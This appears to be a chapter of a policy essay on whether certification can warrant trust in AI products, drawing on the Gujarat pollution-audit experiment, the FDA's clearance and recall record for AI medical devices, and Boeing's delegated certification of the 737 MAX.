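Auditors are under pressure from the clients who hire them, because those clients can decline to hire them again. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when a regulator removes this pressure. Highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year.

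Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, though there were safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

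The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
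- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers repeated readings at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. The difference was largest for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

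The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not just the result of better auditors moving into it. If we assume that auditors never reported a compliant plant as failing, we can use the published averages to estimate how credible a clean report was.

| | Old system | New system |
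|---|---|---|
| Readings that exceeded the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Share of those that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a report of compliance was right | 66% | 92% |

The change is close to the gap between the lax and strict certifiers described earlier, and many of the same firms did the auditing.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, or 28% lower according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues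 capped the top 1% of readings.

The experiment tested the four features as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features also depend on one another. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the readings, and back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants can still hire a lenient auditor next year.

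In 2015, Gujarat extended parts of the system to the whole state. Software now assigns auditors at random, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* confirms that they receive a predetermined fee. J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme doesn't mention back-checks or bonuses, so the experiment's results may not fully apply statewide.

AI assessment has so far copied little of this design.

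| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central fund, at a fixed fee | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
| AI Act, where a notified body takes part | The developer | The developer | An authority monitors the notified body but doesn't routinely repeat its assessments |
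| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Nobody named |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed a certification scheme with a check similar to the back-check, in which reviewers would periodically compare certifiers' results. The quarterly tests under AIUC-1, the insurance standard, re-check the product rather than the auditor. The conflict of interest is greater under delegated certification, where the manufacturer's own employees make the findings, as they did at Boeing.

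Back-checks would be practical for the eye tool. An authority could have a second laboratory run the tool on a secret sample of images and compare its error rate with the one the notified body accepted. The Gujarat engineers had an advantage, however, because they could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney. Two competent laboratories might give a chatbot different scores because they asked it different questions, so the difference would not prove that either laboratory was dishonest.

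### The people who go without

An honest and competent regulator can still do harm by being slow or too cautious. Its officials have more reason to fear approving a tool that misses disease than rejecting or delaying one that works. If they approve a bad tool, the victims may complain and the press may report it, but people who lose their sight because a good tool was rejected or delayed never learn that it could have helped them.

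Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure this cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962, the US Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year then fell by more than half. He found little evidence that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, and concluded that patients lost far more from missing out on innovations than they saved by avoiding useless medicines.

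Other economists have questioned how much of the fall the law caused, because the number of new drugs was already declining before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused thousands of deaths and birth defects. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older safety law, so the disaster supports testing for safety more than it supports the rule that Peltzman criticised. His study is evidence that requiring approval can seriously harm patients, but it does not show how much the requirement would harm users of AI.

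Whether requiring approval before release does more good than harm depends on how long a bad product would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose testing an eye tool takes a year and catches every bad one. A good tool would save the sight of 200 people a year, so 200 people lose their sight while it is tested. A bad tool would cause 400 people a year to lose theirs. If clinics would take three years to notice, testing prevents 1,200 losses for each bad tool and is worthwhile as long as more than one tool in seven is bad. If they would notice in three months, it prevents only 100, so more than two-thirds of tools would have to be bad for testing to be worthwhile. Prior approval therefore makes most sense for failures that users can't detect because they are rare, delayed or invisible.

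Caution also harms some people more than others. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected them. A ban on legal chatbots would hardly affect a tenant with a good lawyer, but a tenant facing eviction without one may have no other source of advice. Suppose a chatbot helps 80 of every 100 tenants without lawyers and harms five. Banning it would spare five people harm but deny help to 80, so the ban would be justified only if the average harm were more than 16 times as great as the average benefit.

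The 92% figure shows how many problems go without adequate help, but it is not evidence that chatbots can provide that help. A tenant without a lawyer also has nobody to notice that the chatbot missed a filing deadline, so she may be harmed more often than a tenant who can show the advice to a professional. Her lack of alternatives is equally a reason to let her use the chatbot and to have somebody test it on problems like hers.

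Regulators have options between a ban and no control. Under tiered approval, they match the scrutiny to the harm a mistake could do. A tool that explains a landlord's letter in plain language might need only registration, while one that tells tenants to withhold rent would need evidence that its advice is sound. Regulators can also approve a tool provisionally, for example in a few clinics that re-examine some of the patients it clears. Patients then get the tool sooner, and the clinics collect evidence that laboratory tests can't provide.

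A public body could preserve more free choice by testing legal chatbots and publishing their error rates while leaving every product on sale. This answers the charge of paternalism, but it returns part of the burden of judging the products to users. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections to mandated disclosure therefore apply again, although one published grade is much easier to use than a page of warnings.

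Paternalism is also a weaker objection where people didn't choose the tool. Stopping a bank from using an unreliable model to screen loan applications takes no freedom away from the applicants. The same is largely true of the eye tool, since the clinic picks it. The objection is strongest against restrictions on chatbots, which people choose themselves and often use for purposes no regulator would think to approve.

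### Low trust and low trustworthiness

Even a fair and well-designed institution may not reassure people who no longer trust institutions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey on confidence in AI companies. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it’s AI’s biggest problem* collects results current in 2026 from the communications firm Edelman, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organisation) and the pollster YouGov.

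| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | US public and AI experts | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Little or none: 59% of the public, 55% of experts |
| Edelman | Global average | Trust in institutions | Business 62%, charities and NGOs 58%, government 52%, media 52% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | UK public | Whether the government, when regulating AI, will put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest | 84% fear that it will |
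| Ada Lovelace Institute | UK public | An independent AI regulator with important powers | 81% support it |
| YouGov | 2,200 UK consumers | Confidence in how businesses use generative AI when interacting with them | Not very or not at all confident: 68% |

These descriptions paraphrase the questions, and small differences in wording can change survey results. The surveys also cover different countries and topics, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. For example, the majority who trust business in general may include many people who don't trust AI companies. Pegasystems, a software company, commissioned the YouGov poll.

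Both Ada Lovelace Institute results come from the UK. Most people fear that the government will favour technology companies, but most also want an independent regulator, so they seem to distrust the institutions they have without rejecting the idea of institutional oversight. Birhane and colleagues cite another UK survey that points the same way, in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI technologies.

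Low public trust does not prove that an institution is untrustworthy. O'Neill's point about well-placed trust also applies to distrust. If the British government does favour technology companies, the 84% have judged it correctly. If it doesn't, some of them may ignore good advice or refuse a reliable eye test. The survey result would be the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about the regulator's conduct, such as how often it rejects products and what it does when an approved one fails.

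In Gujarat, distrust of the audits was accurate. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the back-checks confirmed it. Better publicity would not have fixed the audits. But this distrust came from insiders, and the public usually has much less information.

### Who vouches for the certifier

Goodwill can't resolve the distrust objection, because users who can't judge an AI system would seem even less able to judge the body that certifies it. Judging a certifier requires some idea of what good testing involves. The AI Act appoints another body to supervise the certifier, but this leaves the question of who can judge the supervisor.

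One reply is that a certifier covers many products, so users have far fewer judgements to make. Someone who encounters 40 AI systems might need to know about only three certifiers. Evidence about a certifier also accumulates faster. If engineers re-check a random sample of 300 of its approved products and find no serious fault, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than about 1% of its approvals are unsound. But a mistake about the certifier affects the user's judgement of every product it has approved, including those the user would otherwise have treated with caution.

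A second reply is that a public record lets users, or people acting for them, look up what a certifier has approved, refused and withdrawn. But a record is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Gujarat's regulator had years of audit reports in which nearly every plant met the limit for suspended particles. Anyone who judged the auditors by those reports would have thought the system a success. The reports became informative only when someone went back and measured the chimney emissions again.

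The third reply is that outsiders have their own reasons to expose a bad certifier. A court can demand documents, a journalist can gain from a scandal, and a rival can win customers by showing that a competitor's mark is worthless. They don't have to be impartial, as long as their interests differ from the certifier's. But they tend to focus on visible failures. Courts hear from victims who know they have been harmed, and rivals may keep quiet if they benefit from the same lenient tests. Journalists also depend on their sources. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society.

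These replies replace a question the user can't answer with some that she, or a reporter or patients' group on her behalf, often can. They don't need to understand how the eye tool reads an image to find out who pays the certifier, whether anyone repeats its tests and whether it has ever rejected a product. The answers don't prove that the certifier is sound, so they don't end the regress, but they do reveal its interests and track record, two of the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list.

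Somebody still has to examine the product itself. Hardwig's chain of authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, and in Gujarat it ended with engineers taking samples from chimneys and drains. If each institution in the chain reads only the report of the one below it, adding another supervisor gives the woman no more reason to rely on the eye tool.

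## Does regulatory clearance show that an AI product works? The FDA record

For an AI medical device in the United States, Hardwig's chain of authority usually ends with tests that the manufacturer designed and ran. FDA reviewers read the results and decide whether they support the manufacturer's proposed claims. What a clinic or patient can conclude from a favourable decision therefore depends on which tests the law requires, and it requires much more for some products than for others.

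### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device's class and its novelty determine which route it takes.

- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often means running clinical trials.
- De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without pointing to an earlier product. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category with its own rules.
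- 510(k) clearance is for devices that resemble one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it.

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either work the same way or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of safety question. If the technology differs, the manufacturer also needs data showing that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The data can come from laboratory tests or stored images, and the law does not always require a clinical study.

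Almost every AI device has taken this route. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the totals from the FDA's list as of September 2026.

| Route | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |
| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

The shares were much the same in July 2025, when the list had 1,247 devices (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). The FDA finds devices for the list partly by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource" (quoted by IntuitionLabs).

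Showing that a product is equivalent to an earlier one can prove it only as well as the earlier one was proven. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass from each generation of devices to the next. If nobody tested the first eye tool on patients, showing that a second performs equally well on the same stored images doesn't supply the missing evidence.

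Quality can also decline from one device to the next. If the first tool detects 90% of disease and reviewers accept any successor that scores no more than two percentage points below its predicate, the fifth successor could detect only 80% even though every comparison was satisfactory. A predicate may even have been faulty. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that the rules don't stop a manufacturer from using a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

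The FDA can prevent this by setting requirements for a whole category of products. Its rules for software that diagnoses retinal disease require later applicants to provide clinical performance data too. The FDA set those rules when it authorised IDx-DR, and that decision is also the best example of how much an authorisation can show.

### IDx-DR

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* calls it the first autonomous AI diagnostic, meaning it gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The FDA authorised it in 2018 through the De Novo route.

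Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind it, and his colleagues published the main trial that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training, and an independent reading centre diagnosed the same patients from more detailed images. In advance, the researchers had set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Among the 819 people with results from both the system and the reading centre, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

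A clinic can use these figures to estimate its own results. If 100 of its 1,000 patients have the disease, the system will detect about 87 and miss 13. It will also refer about 84 patients who don't have it. About half of the 171 patients it refers will have the disease, compared with 13 of the 829 it clears (1.6%). The clinic can then decide whether that is good enough for screening, and can tell its patients that a clear result doesn't rule out disease.

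The trial tested the system with the kind of staff and patients it was meant for, and someone other than the developer decided which answers were right. But only about 200 participants had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%. For a subgroup with 20 diseased patients, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. The trial also measured only detection, not whether patients then got treatment or kept their sight.

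### What the public files contain

Windecker and colleagues looked for similar information on all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024, using the FDA's website and published summaries. The table gives their counts as shares of all 903 devices. Their own percentages for study designs and subgroups are higher because they are shares of the 505 devices with a reported study.

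| What the public file contained | Devices | Share of 903 |
|---|---|---|
| A report of a clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% |
| A statement that there was no such study | 218 | 24.1% |
| No information either way | 180 | 19.9% |
| A study identified as prospective, including randomised trials | 53 | 5.9% |
| A randomised trial | 12 | 1.3% |
| A figure for sensitivity | 183 | 20.3% |
| Information by sex | 145 | 16.1% |
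| Information by age | 117 | 13.0% |

A prospective study recruits patients and then tests the device on them, as the IDx-DR trial did, while a retrospective study uses existing records or images. The files don't include the design of 259 of the 505 studies, so the true number of prospective studies may be higher. Still, someone choosing a device would find a sensitivity figure in only about one file in five, often without a clear description of the patients it came from.

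Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a stricter test to 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed links from FDA summaries to a public register of clinical trials and searched for publications. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), posted results for 12 and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 had fewer than 500 participants.

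The figure of three is probably too low. Windecker and colleagues found prospective studies for at least 53 devices in a smaller, earlier group, whereas the later census counted only 30 prospective trials. This kind of search could easily miss a trial that the manufacturer never registered or that the FDA summary doesn't link to. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed company studies and unregistered research.

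Patient outcomes are also an unsuitable test for some products. The IDx-DR trial would not have counted towards the three, because it measured accuracy. But doctors already know that treating retinopathy can save sight, so accurate detection probably helps patients who then get treated. Other devices only process images for a radiologist. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that this was the most common product type, accounting for 58 of 211 newly listed devices. A trial of whether such software reduces deaths would usually be a waste of money. Outcome trials matter most when a tool changes treatment and nobody knows whether the change is an improvement. For example, software that finds more small, slow-growing tumours might lead to more surgery without saving lives.

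FDA reviewers see far more evidence than the public does, so a lack of public evidence doesn't show that a device performs badly. Carey notes that the FDA's releases left out most of what applicants had submitted. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that listed devices have had "a focused review" of safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight. But without a published study, a hospital can't tell whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like its own, so it has to trust that the reviewers asked about this.

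### What a recall measures

If authorisation let through many bad devices, recalls might reveal it. In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a product, sometimes with only a software fix. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

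Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They concluded that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures, and suggested requiring prospective tests or issuing clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

A later study makes the link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues estimated recall risk with a statistical model that accounted for more than 30 other factors. The last column of the table shows the model's estimates for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no recorded safety reports.

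| Clinical study in the public file | Devices | Recalled | Estimated recall risk in the first year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

In the raw figures, devices whose files didn't mention a study were recalled three times as often as devices with a study. After adjustment, Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. They still called this an increased risk because their threshold was an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a much weaker standard than the usual 95%.

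Hardware may explain some of the discrepancy. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner containing AI can be recalled for a fault unrelated to the AI, such as a loose part. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. If hardware devices are also less likely to have a reported clinical study, the analysis would overstate how much lacking a study raises the risk of recall.

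Recalls have a deeper limitation as a measure of quality, because someone has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can act on it:

Chance of a recall = chance of a serious fault × chance that someone detects it and the manufacturer recalls the device

A low recall rate can mean that faults went undetected. Suppose 5% of one group of devices have a serious fault, and hospitals that monitor them closely catch 80% of the faults. The recall rate is 4%. If 20% of another group are faulty but only 10% of the faults are caught, the recall rate is 2%, so the worse group looks twice as safe. If an eye tool misses disease, the fault could easily go undetected, because specialists rarely re-examine the patients it clears.

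Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. But large companies may also sell to more hospitals, which gives more people a chance to find each fault. Recall data can't separate these explanations, because they don't include how often clinicians used each device or how often it was wrong.

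The causes of recalls are more informative than the recall rate. In Ren and colleagues' data, the most commonly reported problem among recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. This is another reason for hospitals to validate devices locally.

### Changing a device after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a surgical instrument better than software that its developer may want to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they intend to make, explains how they will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

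The plan for an eye tool might cover retraining it to work with a new camera. It could require the retrained version to detect at least 87% of the disease cases in a fixed set of images, and bar the manufacturer from releasing a version that fails. The FDA would have approved the test but would not have reviewed the result before the new version was used on patients. If the manufacturer tried dozens of versions on the same images, one might pass by luck, so a good plan would also require new images.

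The first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They remain uncommon. IntuitionLabs' guide to the list reports that 10.2% of new clearances in 2025 included one.

These plans cover changes to the software, but performance can also change while the software stays the same. Windecker and colleagues point to shifts in a clinic's patients and imaging equipment. Clearance has no expiry date that would force a recheck, so the system relies on manufacturers and hospitals to notice and report a decline.

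### Software outside FDA review

Some medical software goes through none of the three routes, because a 2016 law excludes certain software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the factors in the FDA's updated guidance of January 2026 include whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exclusion, so the eye tool remains a device.

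The exclusion is based on the assumption that a professional who can see the reasons for a recommendation can protect the patient from a bad one. This writes the argument for interface aids into law, and the same objection applies, because doctors in experiments have often accepted wrong advice even with the sources in front of them. The assumption may be reasonable for a tool that applies a published dosing rule, which a doctor can look up, but it is much less reasonable for a tool whose most serious errors are omissions.

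The FDA also issued guidance in 2026 that leaves low-risk wellness products largely alone if they promote a healthy lifestyle and don't claim to diagnose or treat disease. The boundary can be narrow. MedTech Dive reports that in 2024 the glucose sensor maker Dexcom gave its over-the-counter products a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature didn't need a premarket submission. Advice to walk after dinner is plausibly about wellness, but advice from the same feature to change an insulin dose would be hard to describe that way.

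Whether a general chatbot is a device depends largely on how its developer intends it to be used, much as it does under the EU's AI Act. The woman with chest pain has therefore probably consulted a product that the FDA has never reviewed. Mesko reports that by September 2026 the agency had not authorised any device that used generative AI or a large language model.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

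In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The paper addresses the difficulty of regulating products that accept questions on almost anything, can answer the same question differently each time, and may change when another company updates the underlying model.

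The paper proposes rating risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, from giving information to acting autonomously, and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. A general explanation of heart disease would rank low on both. Telling the woman that her chest pain can wait until morning directs her action and would rank high for harm.

Several of the paper's questions concern users' ability to judge. According to Mondaq's account, the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients may be less able to assess an answer, and whether a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* adds that the agency is asking whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive. If it decides the disclaimer makes no difference,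 developers will find it harder to avoid regulation by adding one.

For testing, the FDA suggests a competency assessment modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. It would have two parts:

- Benchmarking would use standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different settings.
- Clinical confirmation would check the product under realistic conditions. The developer might run it on past patients' questions, or run it alongside normal care without letting it affect anyone. Clinicians might also judge its answers, or the developer might carry out a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.

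The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be a notable change, because in April the agency had refused to exempt some radiology AI from premarket review, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. In its letter, the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. It also said that manufacturers' own monitoring plans could not replace review, and that new devices still need to be examined even when similar ones have been cleared. Those reasons seem to apply at least as strongly to products whose answers vary.

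Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make this trade readily. The agency's guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to rely on such data. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set the standard a product has to meet. For example, in 1,000 simulated conversations about chest pain, a chatbot might tell five people who need an ambulance to stay at home and send 300 healthy people to hospital. Benchmarking can count these errors, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable.

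Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, points out that the paper also doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, what evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the existing three classes. The firm warns that formal policy could be months or years away. An attorney quoted by MedTech Dive, however, welcomed the paper as an acknowledgement that the technology is "a totally different beast". Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

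### What clearance warrants

For most AI devices, clearance warrants the belief that FDA reviewers examined the manufacturer's evidence and judged the product as safe and effective as an earlier one for a stated use. A hospital therefore has good reason to prefer a cleared tool to a similar one that skipped a required review. Clearance is not evidence that the tool works with the hospital's equipment, that doctors make better decisions with it, or that patients live longer. IDx-DR's authorisation supports a stronger conclusion, because the trial behind it measured errors in the intended setting. The FDA's list contains only products that passed, so nobody can use it to estimate how often the agency rejects bad ones.

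People may infer more than this from the FDA's name. The agency reserves the word "approved" for devices that have gone through premarket approval. Only 21 on the list have, but Windecker and colleagues and Mesko both use "FDA-approved" in their titles for the whole group. If specialists blur the difference, patients are unlikely to notice it. One participant in Jin and colleagues' interviews made a similar inference, but a single case doesn't show how many patients or clinicians take clearance as proof of benefit.

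Organisations also treat clearance as stronger evidence than it is. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, insurers cover cleared devices whether or not they have been shown to improve outcomes, and investors value young companies largely by whether they have clearance. Developers use it to sell tools in poorer countries that lack the means to assess them. A company that can get these benefits from a 510(k) has little financial reason to pay for a trial.

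Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence. Developers would test a device on varied existing data before clearance, then in a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and finally in an outcome trial of at least 2,000. The last figure would often be too small. Suppose 2% of patients would lose their sight within the study period without an eye tool and 1.5% with it. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs this many patients in each group:

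16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 11,000

Here p is the average risk and d is the difference in risk. A trial of 22,000 people would be expensive, and the developer might replace the software before the trial ended. Such a trial makes sense only for tools whose effect on patients is important and uncertain.

Cheaper measures could close much of the gap. Manufacturers could publish the error rates they already submit, with the number and type of patients behind each figure and the software version tested. The FDA could publish how many AI applications it refuses. Hospitals could record how often they use each tool, so that fault reports could be compared with the number of patients.

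They could also look for unreported errors. Suppose 100 clinics each had specialists re-examine 30 randomly chosen patients whom the eye tool had cleared. If a tenth of all patients had the disease and the tool performed as IDx-DR did in its trial, the specialists would find about 47 missed cases among the 3,000. If its sensitivity had fallen to 75%, they would find about 89. No single clinic would notice the change from its own 30 patients, but the pooled results would give the FDA grounds to demand a correction or let a time-limited clearance lapse.

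## What happens when a manufacturer certifies its own product? The Boeing 737 MAX

FDA reviewers rely on tests that manufacturers run, but they read the results and make the decision themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Under this system of delegated certification, Boeing employees made many of these decisions for the 737 MAX airliner, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

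Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was conventional software with rules written by engineers, not AI trained on data, so the case is evidence about certification rather than machine learning.

### What MCAS did

The most detailed technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The MAX was an update of an older 737, and its aerodynamics put it at risk of breaking handling rules in some high-speed turns. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that changed how heavy the control column felt to the pilot by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low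 speeds. The panel's chair described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS acted on only one. It could not compare their readings, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the actual angle was safe.

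Boeing relied on pilots to correct such a mistake. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome the stabiliser's movement. A pilot who took eight seconds to respond would face twice as much movement as one who took four. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times, which was meant for test pilots who know what fault is coming. It cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time.

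The panel questioned Boeing's reliability calculation too. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To meet this target, Boeing took credit for a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

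The panel said this was not a standard way to show compliance. The discount makes sense only if the failure is much less dangerous in ordinary flight. Both aircraft got into trouble while climbing after take-off, which suggests that the failure was not much less dangerous in ordinary flight.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates these decisions through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, explains the division of work. The FAA sets the safety standards and chooses which functions to delegate. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply data to a unit within the company, whose members decide whether the data show compliance. Boeing employs these members, but legally they act for the FAA, which audits their work.

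According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first kept responsibility for accepting about 60% of the MAX's certification plans, but later delegated more of them. It also kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The panel believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

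Boeing's procedures also made it harder for unit members to consult the FAA. A member with a difficult question had to try to settle it inside the unit first. Members could contact FAA engineers directly about some technical points, but then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

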